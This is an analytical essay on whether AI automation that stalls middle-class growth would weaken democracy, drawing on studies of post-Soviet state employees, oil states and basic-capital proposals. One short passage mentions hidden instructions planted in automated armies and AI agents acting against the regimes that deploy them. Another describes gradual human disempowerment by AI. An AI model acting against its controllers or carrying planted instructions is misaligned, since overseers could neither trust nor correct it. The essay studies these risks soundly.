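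If crises unseat rulers and development determines what follows, a stall would create more occasions for change but make each one less likely to produce a lasting democracy. The rates below are invented, except for the 6% annual rate at which poor democracies break down, which comes from the GovAI talk.

| | Middle class keeps growing | Middle class stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that an authoritarian government falls | 5% | 10% |
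| Share of falls that lead to democracy | 50% | 20% |
| Chance per year that an autocracy becomes a democracy | 2.5% | 2% |
| Chance per year that a democracy breaks down | 1% | 6% |
| Share of years spent as a democracy, in the long run | 71% | 25% |

If an autocracy becomes a democracy with probability a each year, and a democracy breaks down with probability b, then in the long run the country is democratic for a share a / (a + b) of the time. Authoritarian governments fall twice as often in the stalled country as in the one that kept growing, but the stalled country is democratic only a quarter of the time. Even if every fall led to democracy, the stalled country's share would be about 63%, still below that of the growing country, because its democracies break down more often.

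The more hopeful possibility is that people would remain educated when jobs disappeared. Treisman regards income as a rough measure of a larger process that includes schooling and city life, and cites an estimate that the spread of primary education accounts for half of the rise in democracy between 1870 and 2000. A country full of literate, urban and underemployed people might be ready for democracy and also have many triggers for it. In that case, the 20% in the table would be too low. Poor countries have rarely had that combination on a large scale, so there is little historical evidence about it.

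### Four uprisings since 2024

Young people led large protests in Kenya and Bangladesh in 2024 and in Nepal and Madagascar in 2025. The leader lost power in three of the four countries.

| Country | Immediate cause | What happened to the leader | Government afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, June 2024 | A bill that raised taxes | President William Ruto withdrew the bill and stayed in office | Same president, with an election due in 2027 |
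| Bangladesh, July 2024 | Quotas for government jobs | Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled | Interim government, then one elected in February 2026 |
| Nepal, September 2025 | A ban on social media, and corruption | Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned | Interim government, then a parliament elected in March 2026 |
| Madagascar, September 2025 | Water and power cuts | President Andry Rajoelina fled | Colonel Michael Randrianirina took power in October 2025 and promised elections within two years |

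Jobs for graduates were the central issue only in Bangladesh. A court had restored a rule that reserved 30% of civil service posts for descendants of veterans of the 1971 independence war. Students saw secure jobs going to families close to the ruling party, the kind of favoritism that Hirschman and Rothschild argue destroys tolerance of inequality. In Nepal, young people shared pictures of politicians' children living in luxury while many of their own generation left to work abroad. Work was also scarce in Kenya and Madagascar, but the protesters' first demands were about taxes in Kenya and basic services in Madagascar.

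AI does not explain these events. Bangladeshi students had marched against the same quotas in 2018, and complaints about corruption, taxes and power cuts go back even further. The uprisings are useful only as a guide to what frustrated young people might do if AI later made good jobs scarcer.

These four uprisings are also an imperfect test of whether authoritarian governments would fall. Kenya and Nepal already chose their governments in competitive elections. Bangladesh under Hasina is the clearest case of blocked hopes helping to bring down an authoritarian government, and the election that followed excluded her party, the Awami League. Soldiers took over only in Madagascar, by far the poorest of the four, as Kennedy's finding would suggest. But Nepal is poor too, and it went on to hold an election. Many other countries with large numbers of jobless graduates had no uprising, so counting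 only these four would exaggerate how often frustration brings governments down.

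## The case that the kind of middle class matters more than its size

The Bangladeshi students who brought down Sheikh Hasina in 2024 were competing for civil service jobs that would have made them depend on her government for their salaries. Some political scientists think this kind of dependence matters more for democracy than the size of the middle class. They expect a middle class to support democracy only when its living does not depend on the ruler. If they are right, AI could make democracy less likely without shrinking the middle class, by moving people from private jobs into state ones.

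### Moore's bourgeoisie and O'Donnell's juntas

Barrington Moore's "No bourgeoisie, no democracy" means that democracy needs a bourgeoisie, not that a bourgeoisie guarantees democracy. Barnes (2024), reviewing Bryn Rosenfeld's *The Autocratic Middle Class*, complains that many readers have taken it to mean that a country with a bourgeoisie will become a democracy. Moore's own cases contradict that reading. English merchants and commercial landowners were independent enough to resist the king. German and Japanese industrialists were weaker and allied themselves with landowners and the state, and both countries later turned to fascism. The French crown drew much of the middle class into royal service, which Moore claimed delayed the revolution and therefore democracy, as Asatryan and Kalpakian (2021) note in *The autocratic middle class*.

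In 1973 the Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell offered an explanation for why much of the middle class had supported military coups in two of South America's most industrialized countries, Brazil in 1964 and Argentina in 1966. In his account, factories that made simple goods for the home market had run out of room to grow, and inflation and shortages of foreign currency followed. Populist governments had helped workers organize, and the workers' demands alarmed managers, officials and army officers who wanted stability and foreign investment. The middle class feared disorder and the loss of its advantage over workers, so it accepted rule by generals and technocrats.

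Many of these people worked for private employers. Independence from the state may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for a democratic middle class, because people who are free to oppose a dictator may still prefer one to a government elected by the poor.

### Careers in the state

Russia's middle class grew quickly in the 2000s while its government became more authoritarian. Rosenfeld, a political scientist at Cornell University, told Kempf (2021), in *Middle Class Support for Autocracies Podcast #32*, that this puzzle led to her book. Governments in the region were expanding the middle class on purpose. In 2004 Nursultan Nazarbayev, then president of Kazakhstan, described the middle class as the part of society that "has something to lose, which does not want a revolution". One Kazakh social scientist included never opposing the existing order among the criteria for being middle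 class, which would rule out a democratic middle class by definition.

*The Autocratic Middle Class* (Rosenfeld 2021) defines the middle class as people with at least some higher education and a white-collar job. Asatryan and Kalpakian report from the book that the state employs 59% of this group in Russia and 81% in Belarus. They object that many academics and teachers in the region are poor, so education is a bad guide to who is middle class. The objection would be serious for an argument about consumption, but Rosenfeld's is about whom people depend on, and a badly paid teacher in a state school may depend on the government more than a well-paid one.

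The broadest test uses a 2006 survey by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which recorded people's job histories in 27 post-communist countries. Across all of them, middle-class people supported democracy more than others did, but in the authoritarian countries this was true only of those with private-sector jobs. Rosenfeld (2020), in *State Dependency and the Limits of Middle Class Support for Democracy*, reports that the result holds under different measures of class and support for democracy, and that it does not come from state employees hiding their views, from their opinions about redistribution, or from a communist upbringing.

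Rosenfeld explains this mostly by material interests. Professionals who have spent their careers working for the state have contacts and skills that private employers may not want, and a new government may replace them with its own supporters. Where officials, doctors and teachers supplement low salaries with informal payments, the rule of law would also threaten part of their income. Leaving state employment is hard because there are few private alternatives. In 2016, Belarus had no private hospitals, and in Russia about 6.5% of hospitals were private.

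People who already like authoritarian government may also choose to work for it, in which case the jobs would not be changing anyone's mind. Rosenfeld checked this in several ways:

- In a survey of Russian undergraduates, those who chose state careers supported democracy at the same rate as those who chose private ones.
- A Ukrainian survey interviewed the same people in 2003, 2004 and 2007. Middle-class people's support for democracy fell after they joined the state sector, not before.
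- Among Moscow protesters, Rosenfeld compared state employees who had probably started work under Boris Yeltsin, when Russia was at least officially democratizing, with those who started later.

The Ukrainian evidence is the strongest because it follows individuals, although the Orange Revolution of 2004–05 happened between the interviews and may have changed opinions for other reasons. The Moscow comparison gives some support to the rival explanation, that people choose jobs to suit their politics. If they do, state employees hired under Yeltsin should have been the most likely to protest against Vladimir Putin's government, and they were. Their share of the protesters was 0.87 times their share of Moscow's population, compared with 0.79 for those hired in Putin's first two terms and 0.78 for those hired under Dmitry Medvedev. Rosenfeld calls this evidence "mixed". Even the Yeltsin group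 was underrepresented among the protesters, and the surveys did not record when people had started work, so the comparison assumes that they joined the state by the age of 25.

### Who marched in Moscow

After a fraudulent parliamentary election in December 2011, Russians held their largest protests in years, which journalists often described as a revolt of the middle class. *Reevaluating the Middle-Class Protest Paradigm* (2017), also by Rosenfeld, tests that description with a method from epidemiology. Researchers studying a rare disease often compare people who have it with a sample of other people, instead of following a whole population until a few fall ill. Rosenfeld treated protesters as the cases and compared them with a survey of about 34,000 Russians, using a statistical model that allows for the possibility that some people in the survey might have protested too.

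The Levada Center, an independent pollster, interviewed people at four Moscow demonstrations between December 2011 and January 2013, choosing them at fixed intervals in the crowd. Only the last two surveys, with 1,130 respondents, included a question about state employment. The answers to it therefore describe people who were still marching at least nine months after the election, when fear of losing a state job may have kept others at home.

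Moscow's state professionals were much less likely to protest than private ones, but more likely than people outside the middle class. Private professionals made up 2.13 times as large a share of the protesters as of the city's population. The figure was 1.18 for state professionals, 0.76 for people outside both the middle class and the state sector, and 0.19 for lower-level state workers. After Rosenfeld controlled for differences such as age, sex and ideology, the estimated chance of protesting was 18.1% for a private professional and 13.4% for a state one, about a quarter lower.

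Rosenfeld estimates that another 90,000 people would have protested if state professionals had turned out at the same rate as private-sector professionals. That would have increased turnout by less than 5%, because the same model implies that about 1.9 million people in Moscow and the surrounding region took part. Even the organizers put the largest single crowds below 200,000, so the estimated difference in turnout between the two groups is more believable than the head count.

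About 37% of middle-class protesters identified with democratic political forces, compared with 25% of other protesters. Among middle-class protesters, the odds of doing so were about a third lower for state employees, with other traits held equal. Most middle-class protesters did not identify with these forces, and Asatryan and Kalpakian conclude that they mainly wanted a better social and economic deal from the government.

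### Independence that lasts for generations

If dependence on the state makes people cautious, a country whose middle class developed independently should still be more democratic than one whose government created its middle class. Lankina and Libman (2021), in *The Two-Pronged Middle Class*, tested this within Russia, where every district has had the same national laws. They looked for traces of the *meshchane*, a legal category of townspeople under the tsars that made up 10.7% of the empire's population in 1897. Most were small traders, craftsmen and employers, and a growing number were teachers and pharmacists.

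Lankina and Libman matched the 1897 census to about 2,000 present-day districts, leaving out Moscow and St. Petersburg, and compared how competitive the 1996 presidential election was in each. They measured competition by the effective number of candidates, which is 2 when two candidates split the vote equally and falls towards 1 as one candidate's share nears 100%. A district where *meshchane* had made up 30% of the population had about 0.45 more effective candidates than a district with none, compared with an average of 3.32. When they also controlled for present-day wealth and urbanization, the estimated difference fell to about 0.24. Regions with more *meshchane* also had a freer press in 1999.

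They think families passed on education and experience of business. The Bolsheviks needed educated people so badly that they hired members of the old middle class as professionals. Experience of business survived in the legal markets of the 1920s and later in the black market. The peasants and workers whom the Soviet state turned into office staff had less of both. It is therefore not enough to know who employs a person now, since two doctors in the same state hospital may come from families with very different habits.

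The effect is moderate, and a vote split among many candidates does not necessarily show support for democracy, because some candidates may be authoritarian. By the 2012 presidential election the pattern was weaker and less reliable, which Lankina and Libman attribute to educated voters staying away from elections that had become less honest. The effects of an independent middle class may last a century, but a government can apparently suppress them within about fifteen years.

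China's middle class is the largest that a state has helped to create. The political scientist Jie Chen surveyed residents of three Chinese cities and argued in 2013 that most of the middle class valued individual rights but had little interest in competitive elections. He also argued that those who depended on the state were less inclined towards democracy. Lankina and Libman draw on Chen's work to argue more broadly that middle classes created by rapid, state-led development often have little experience of private markets and may hesitate to challenge the governments that support them. Opinion surveys in an authoritarian country can overstate loyalty, because some people will not tell a stranger that they want to change the government. This would explain the difference between state employees and others only if state employees hid their views more, which is possible because they have more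 to lose.

### Movements led by workers

Most theories of democratization give the middle class more attention than industrial workers. Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *Who Revolts?*, collected data on opposition movements against governments around the world from 1900 to 2006 and recorded which social group dominated each one. Democracy followed more often when industrial workers or the urban middle class led the movement than when other groups did or when there was no organized mass opposition. With the two groups separated and other explanations allowed for, the evidence was "very robust" for industrial workers and "mixed" for the middle class. An earlier version of the paper, *Who Revolt?*, had data up to 2012 and its results were more favorable to the middle class, so the middle-class finding seems to depend on choices about data and method.

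*We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), written for general readers, suggests that workers succeed because unions, international labor networks and social democratic parties let them organize a sustained challenge. Peasant movements rarely led to democratic reform. The article contrasts Tunisia, where organized labor belonged to the coalition that negotiated a peaceful transition after 2011, with Egypt, where urban professionals dominated the movement and democracy soon collapsed. Tunisia is a weaker example now, because President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021 and has ruled largely unchecked since. *Striking it Free?*, a separate study of civil resistance, also found that campaigns that included national trade unions were more likely to succeed quickly and more likely to lead to democracy.

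The movement data seem to conflict with Rosenfeld's surveys, in which working-class people were no more inclined to support democracy than the state middle class. In Moscow, too, working-class protesters were unlikely to identify as democrats. But the surveys measure what individuals prefer, while the movement data measure what happens when a group organizes. Workers who care mostly about wages can still stop production and force a dictator to negotiate. In much of the former Soviet Union, independent unions are too weak to do this, so workers there may lack both a preference for democracy and the power to force negotiations.

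Belarus in 2020 fits parts of both accounts. Rosenfeld told Kempf that discontent had been building since a 2015 law that taxed the unemployed and classed entrepreneurs in the informal economy as "social parasites". These groups and a large independent trade union were important in starting the protests. A growing private technology sector had also created more jobs outside the state. State professionals were slower to join the protests. President Alexander Lukashenko remained in power.

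Protest may also have become less effective since the period covered by Dahlum and colleagues' data. Dahl et al. (2026) caution in *Only a Moment in Time* that claims of such a decline rest largely on descriptive patterns and smoothed trends.

### If AI changes who employs people

None of these studies is about AI, so applying them to it is inference. The finding about workers implies that a country could lose more politically if factories never open than if call centers never hire, even if the jobs paid the same. Robots replacing export manufacturing, which Boix worries about, would then matter more for democracy than the threat to office work. But the data show what happens when workers lead a movement, not that having more factory workers makes such a movement more likely. In China, which bans independent unions, tens of millions of factory workers have not produced such a movement. Office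 workers might also be able to organize, though a foreign client can move a call center's work more easily than an owner can move a steel mill.

The findings about state employment suggest another risk. A government facing angry graduates could hire them. The middle class would then stay the same size when measured by occupation, and perhaps by income, but more of its members would depend on the ruler.

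As a rough illustration, suppose a country has a million professionals, 600,000 in private jobs and 400,000 in state jobs, and AI eliminates half of the private jobs. Suppose also that each group protests at its Moscow rate. The last column sets the original number of protesters at 100.

| | Private professionals | State professionals | In lower-skilled private work | Protesters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
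| Before AI | 600,000 | 400,000 | 0 | 100 |
| The state hires those who lose their jobs | 300,000 | 700,000 | 0 | 84 |
| They take lower-skilled private work | 300,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 | 77 |

In the illustration, state hiring reduces the number of protesters by 16%, while letting people fall out of the middle class reduces it by 23%. A larger state-dependent middle class is worse for the opposition than a private one, but not obviously worse than a shrinking middle class. The illustration probably exaggerates the drop in the third row, because an accountant who has to drive a taxi keeps an education and expectations that most other drivers lack. Hirschman and Rothschild would expect that person to be angry. Rosenfeld doubts that the anger would help democracy much, because privatization after communism pushed many state professionals into poverty and did not make them democrats.

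Governments could also bring the new private-sector jobs under state control. Rosenfeld told Kempf that the Russian state had used recent economic crises to extend its reach into banking, finance and high technology. If AI made a few technology companies very profitable, an authoritarian government would have a reason to control them, and their engineers might come to depend on the state while keeping the same jobs.

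Hiring on this scale costs money, and Rosenfeld thinks unlimited growth of the state is unsustainable and expects it to lead to crises. A government whose export industries had lost business to AI might have the most graduates to hire and the least revenue to pay them. State employees know whom to blame when their salaries fall, so they may turn on the government. But Rosenfeld thinks they usually want another government that will look after them better, which makes it more likely that one authoritarian regime will replace another. This is a more specific version of the prediction that a stall would bring more upheavals and fewer lasting democracies. Whether governments could support people with cash transfers instead of jobs is a separate question.

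### Beyond the former Soviet Union

Rosenfeld's findings may not apply outside post-communist countries, whose governments once employed almost everyone. Few developing countries have states of that size. Rosenfeld shows that a communist upbringing does not explain the differences between people within the 27 countries. But all 27 have a communist past, so comparing them cannot show what state employment does where communism never existed. Chen's evidence does not solve this problem, because a communist party rules China.

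Some evidence suggests that the argument applies elsewhere. Rosenfeld cites a survey showing that, before the Arab Spring, half of young people in the Middle East wanted public-sector jobs, and thinks the state's failure to provide them contributed to the uprisings. Egypt's democracy was then short-lived, as Rosenfeld's argument would predict, since many of Hosni Mubarak's opponents were not committed to what replaced him.

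Benin is a counterexample, because people who depended on the state for their income helped end a dictatorship there. In 1989 its Marxist military government could no longer pay its staff, and teachers and civil servants went on strike. The president, Mathieu Kérékou, agreed to a national conference, lost a free election in 1991 and stepped down. Benin then held competitive elections for more than two decades. Its transition is also hard to explain with Treisman's account, because the country was poor.

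Independence from the state might also matter less in very poor countries because someone with a private job that pays $8 a day may not have enough security to use that independence. Wietzke and Sumner think most people who have recently left poverty are not yet well off enough to have the political effects that theorists traditionally expect of a middle class. They see some pressure for reform from people who want to protect modest savings and property, or who have become better educated. They also see growing conflict between this vulnerable group and the more affluent middle class above it, which could undermine a transition to stable democracy.

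## The case that AI would make rulers need their citizens less

Teachers and civil servants were able to help bring down Benin's dictatorship in 1989 because the government could not run the country without them. Theories of democratization usually assume that rulers need people as workers who might strike, as taxpayers, or as soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Several writers on AI doubt that this dependence will last. If machines did the work and AI companies paid the taxes, people of every class would have little left to withhold from their rulers, so the size of the middle class and who employs it would matter less.

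### Four versions of the argument

The researcher Ben Garfinkel made an early version of this argument in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021). States have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common only for the last two hundred. Garfinkel explains the change with Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites share power when refusing would be worse for them. Industrialization gave elites less to lose from sharing power, since voters can divide a landed estate more easily than a car factory. It also made refusing to share more dangerous, because crowded cities, mass armies and long supply chains gave ordinary people new ways to cause trouble.

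Automation would undo both changes. Machines do not strike or resist conscription, and automated police could put down protests. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, since a large population living on welfare payments might demand heavy redistribution. Garfinkel estimated that, under certain conditions, there is about a 4 in 5 chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years than today.

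The long historical record supports this forecast less than it seems to. If industry caused the spread of democracy, earlier farming states are weak evidence about industrial ones, and only the theory supports the forecast. Garfinkel concedes that the theory neglects culture and cannot explain many historical cases.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power. A government that taxes wages earns more when its citizens are educated, so it builds schools, and schooling also helps people make demands. Once AI brings in the money, the government no longer has that financial reason to build schools.

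Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of it in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to supply similar shares in ordinary countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. They expect this curse to be worse than the one caused by oil, because AI will not run out and could also replace soldiers and officials.

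Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that all this could happen without anyone planning it. Even a totalitarian state needs human agents, who can refuse orders and come from the population they police. Governments would replace them step by step, to save money and keep up with rival states, and each step might look like an improvement, with less crime and better services. Garfinkel mostly fears a small human elite, as do Drago and Laine. Kulveit and colleagues think the elite could lose influence too, as AI systems draft the laws and advise the politicians who pass them.

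*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel 2026), a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted, gives the fourth version, which adds competition between kinds of government. In the studies von Knebel reviews, democratization raised income per person by about 20%, and democracies won an unusually large share of their wars. Democracies also handled information better than central planners. He thinks this is the advantage AI is most likely to erase, since a dictator could use AI to process a whole country's data in one place. He also links the right to vote to conscription, because most European countries adopted universal suffrage around major wars, when governments needed willing soldiers. Unlike Garfinkel, he doubts that fear of revolt drove democratization.

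Von Knebel chose to study transitions that rulers led or helped along, so it is unsurprising that rulers' interests explain so much of what he found. He also left out influences such as democratic neighbors and earlier experience of political pluralism. His review therefore shows that AI could weaken several supports of democracy, but not whether the others would be enough to sustain it.

### The people a ruler would still need

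A dictator depends above all on the officials and officers who run the state and put down revolts. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that obeyed the dictator's commands could end that dependence. But an automated army could make coups more likely, because insiders might plant hidden instructions in it or outsiders might hack it. A ruler who replaced soldiers with AI would also rely on the few engineers who maintained it, and perhaps on a foreign supplier.

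*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. AI agents have no loyalty or sense of sacrifice that a regime can draw on, and they can break its laws or act against it. Automation would also increase the number of people who have lost their place in the economy and have reason to resent the government. This argument differs from the four above on whether rulers can control the AI they use, which cannot be determined from political history.

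The case that AI would make rulers independent of their citizens is also much stronger for complete automation than for partial automation. If machines did 90% of the work in a port, the workers who did the rest could still shut it down, and each of them would have more bargaining power than before. A ruler might respond by paying those few generously and ignoring everyone else. The ruler would then need the consent of fewer people, and most of the middle class could lose its influence long before automation was complete.

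### What oil did to democracy

Rentier states that export oil offer the closest existing test of these arguments. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, outside the Middle East as well as inside it. He tested three explanations and found at least some support for each:

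- Governments with oil money can tax lightly and spend on patronage, so people have less reason to demand a say.
- They can spend more on their security forces.
- Growth based on oil may not bring the social changes, such as more schooling and new kinds of work, that modernization theory credits with producing democracy.

The last of these is close to what would happen if AI raised national income while the middle class stood still.

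Comparing oil countries with others can mislead because they differ in many ways besides oil. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and country fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with itself over time. They found no sign that oil hindered democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they judged that only 8 fitted the idea of a "resource curse", in which resource wealth holds democracy back. In 19, democracy and resource wealth rose and fell together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

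In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often when only countries with more than $500 of oil income per person were counted as producers. Oil states also became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, so comparing them with their own past had shown no curse. But countries without oil moved further and faster toward democracy.

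Andersen and Ross's explanation is that governments did not receive most of the oil money until the 1970s. Before then, a few Western companies controlled the trade and kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalized the oilfields or renegotiated the contracts, and their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974, according to one study that Andersen and Ross cite. They admit that they cannot prove that nationalization caused the change.

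The size of the effect is uncertain. If the change came in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point on a 100-point scale over five years. If it came in 1984, the drop was 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low, because they include countries that were already democracies, which oil does not seem to harm.

Latin America may be an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning, who found that dictatorships with oil there were more likely to democratize than those without it. But a later review by Ross (2013), *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. The oil record therefore supports the claim that money from outside the population helps existing dictators stay in power, which is narrower than the claim in *The Intelligence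 Curse*.

### Norway and the Gulf

In Ross's 2001 ranking, fuel exports were worth 13.5% of national income in Norway and 12% in Iran, though Iran's figure was from 1983. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and a capable civil service, so it already had institutions to control the money when it found oil. Its national fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

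Norway's experience is therefore reassuring about democracies that come to live partly on AI income, but offers little reassurance about dictatorships that do. It is also an incomplete test, because oil never made Norwegians' labor worthless. They still work, pay income tax and can strike.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently dictators can treat people whose taxes they do not need. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and both later earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from oil and gas. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor while the president's circle took the money.

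The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think rulers share oil money when they fear for their survival. Oman's sultan, for example, fought an armed rebellion until the mid-1970s. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but expect rulers to stop sharing if AI surveillance and drones remove the threat of revolt.

Von Knebel thinks Gulf-style autocracies might be the most stable kind, since generous services win them popular support. The Gulf monarchies are also a rough test of what happens when rulers do not need their citizens' labor, because foreigners without political rights do most of the private-sector work there. The rulers have kept paying their citizens for half a century, which counts against the prediction that governments abandon people they don't need, but they have not given those citizens the power to replace them.

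### Countries that import their AI

Few developing countries will own much of the AI that replaces their workers, whereas an oil state owns the oil under its land. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that a handful of rich countries hold most of the advanced chips, and that AI companies can move their profits to low-tax countries, beyond the reach of governments where their customers live.

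The difference matters for government revenue. Suppose AI takes over work that used to pay wages of 10 in a country with a national income of 100. Employers pay AI companies 4 for the same work and save the other 6. Governments tax wages and ordinary profits at 20%, and a government that has AI companies of its own takes half of their income, much as an oil state would. To keep the example simple, the AI companies have no costs and the displaced workers find no new jobs.

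| | Who gets the money that used to pay wages | Tax before AI | Tax after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with its own AI companies | Its employers and its AI companies | 2 | 3.2 |
| Country whose employers rent foreign AI | Its employers and foreign AI companies | 2 | 1.2 |
| Country that did the work for foreign clients | Foreign clients and foreign AI companies | 2 | 0 |

A government that has its own AI companies collects more revenue as jobs disappear, so its incentives could resemble those of an oil state. China is the main authoritarian country in this position, and the United Arab Emirates, home of the AI company G42, may join it. The strength of these incentives depends on how much the owners of AI earn. In the scenarios of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), their income settles near an eighth of national output if prices and market shares stay as they are, and approaches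 half if both rise with automation. For comparison, fuel exports in Ross's ranking were worth 13.5% of national income in Norway and 46% in Kuwait, although export sales and owners' income are different measures.

The Philippines is closer to the bottom row, because its call centers serve foreign companies. Its government would lose taxpayers and gain no AI income, which is nearly the reverse of an oil state's position, so it might need its remaining taxpayers more. The history of oil supports this, since Andersen and Ross found no strong evidence of an oil curse in the decades when foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments ended that period by seizing the oilfields, but a government that seized a data center would not get the next model or a supply of chips.

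Losing jobs to AI could still keep such a country authoritarian for the reasons Boix and Rosenfeld give. The argument that rulers will no longer need anyone adds little there, at least at first. A ruler could buy foreign AI to replace clerks and police, but would have to pay for it with money from citizens, exports or a foreign sponsor.

Importing countries could try to tax AI where people use it. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage charge on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. Their version exempts AI sold between businesses, so it would miss much of the AI that replaces office workers. It would also raise nothing for a country whose call centers had closed, because the AI would be serving customers elsewhere. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* suggests that a state that does not own the AI should combine taxes on robots and digital services with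 data centers on its own soil. Many poor countries would struggle to build those data centers.

A smaller role for labor need not make workers poorer. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialized economies, technology that cut labor's share of national income would raise wages. A government might then collect more of its revenue from companies while the middle class grew richer. The estimate includes no poor country and assumes competitive markets, which might not exist if a few AI suppliers dominate.

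### Could transfers replace wages?

Cash from the government could keep people in the middle class as economists define it, by income, but it would not make them independent if the same government could stop the payments. The state employees in Rosenfeld's surveys had careers to lose. Still, a doctor in a state hospital has a skill the government needs, while a person living on a grant may not. Kulveit and colleagues expect that governments, which used to depend on citizens for taxes, would gain economic leverage over them through redistribution.

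*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control they give citizens over the companies and machines that produce it. A universal basic income gives the least, because citizens only receive money. A national investment fund gives somewhat more, since the government can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. Universal basic capital goes further by making each citizen a shareholder.

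They think the fear that governments will stop paying may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value, especially the elderly. But most of those countries are democracies where the elderly vote and everyone else expects to grow old. In authoritarian countries, the best evidence that payments can last comes from the Gulf monarchies, which are rich. Timing may also matter. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* points out that if a government waits until the labor market collapses, recipients will have little power to bargain over the size or security of their income.

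Boix prefers universal basic capital to a basic income. He worries that a guaranteed income would discourage work and schooling, let employers pay less, and anger voters who still had steady jobs. Under his plan, which he traces to Thomas Paine, every child would receive a fixed sum of capital at birth. They could spend only the returns, and only as adults. A tax on robots could pay for it. He would introduce the plan only if AI created a permanently unemployed class.

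Boix's reasons for the plan concern incentives, but it could also protect people from their rulers. A government can stop a monthly grant with one official decision, but to take people's shares it must confiscate property, which courts might resist and which would alarm other owners. These protections are weak in authoritarian countries. The ban on selling shares also requires an institution to hold the capital for the owners, and a government that controlled it could freeze a critic's account. The ban would also prevent people from moving their wealth abroad, although in Boix's own theory mobility protects wealth from the state. Without the ban, ownership might not stay widespread. Russia gave its citizens privatization vouchers in 1992, and many sold them cheaply.

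Workers can strike, which gives them a power that people living on dividends lack. Trammell and Ho consider an extreme way to recreate this power, in which citizens would own machines fitted with switches to shut them down. They mention the idea mainly to illustrate what full control would mean, and acknowledge that it would be very risky if done badly. A dictator would have no obvious reason to agree to it.

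Cost is a further obstacle in countries that import their AI. Suppose a government wanted Boix's plan to give every adult $15 a day, about the level at which World Bank economists count people in East Asia as middle class. At a 4% return, that takes about $137,000 of capital per person. If the returns are reinvested until the owner turns 18, the government must put in about $68,000 at birth. In a country with an average income of $10,000 and 20 births a year per thousand people, this would cost about 13.5% of national income every year. Many poor countries collect little more than that in total taxes, and the first payments would come 18 years after the plan began.

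## Does rising income make countries democratic?

Lipset noticed in 1959 that richer countries are more often democracies, and most theories of how a middle-class stall would affect democracy start from that pattern. Political scientists and economists have argued for almost thirty years about what causes it. Rising income might create democracies or only help them survive. Or some older cause might have made certain countries both rich and democratic, in which case a stall might not affect democracy. Most of the studies measure income per person rather than the middle class, because historians can estimate income for many countries back to the nineteenth century.

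### Counting changes of government

In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi pointed out that the link between income and democracy could arise in two ways. Dictatorships might become democracies as they grow richer. Or dictatorships might fall at any income, for many reasons, while the democracies that replace them last only in rich countries. Either process would eventually make most rich countries democratic.

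Przeworski and Limongi grouped the years that countries spent under dictatorship between 1950 and 1990 by income per person, and calculated how often dictatorships in each group became democracies. They used the same method to calculate how often democracies broke down. *Endogenous Democratization* (Boix and Stokes, 2003) reproduces the results in 1985 prices. Below $1,000 per person, 12% of democracies broke down each year, and above $7,000 none did. The rate at which dictatorships became democracies rose from under 1% a year in the poorest group to 6% between $6,000 and $7,000, but fell to 2.9% above that. Przeworski and Limongi concluded that there were "no grounds to believe that economic development breeds democracies".

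That fall from 6% to 2.9% is based on only three transitions, two in 33 years of dictatorship in the $6,000 to $7,000 group and one in 35 years in the group above it. Boix and Stokes argue that few rich dictatorships were left to count because development had already turned the others into democracies at lower incomes. Przeworski and Limongi had listed 19 dictatorships that reached $4,115, the income at which a country had an even chance of being a democracy. Chile and Czechoslovakia democratized in the year they reached it, and five others, including South Korea and Poland, did so within four years.

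The count also started too late. Of the 20 countries that entered the data with more than $4,000 per person, 17 were already democracies, so data starting in 1950 don't cover how they became democratic. Boix and Stokes extended the data back to 1850. Before 1925, a country's yearly chance of becoming a democracy rose from under 5% at an income of $1,000 to more than 20% at $3,500. After 1945, the chance rose only from about 1% to about 6%, over a much wider range of incomes. One reason is that the Soviet Union kept Eastern Europe authoritarian regardless of income. When Boix and Stokes leave out the Soviet-dominated countries, the estimated effect of income roughly doubles.

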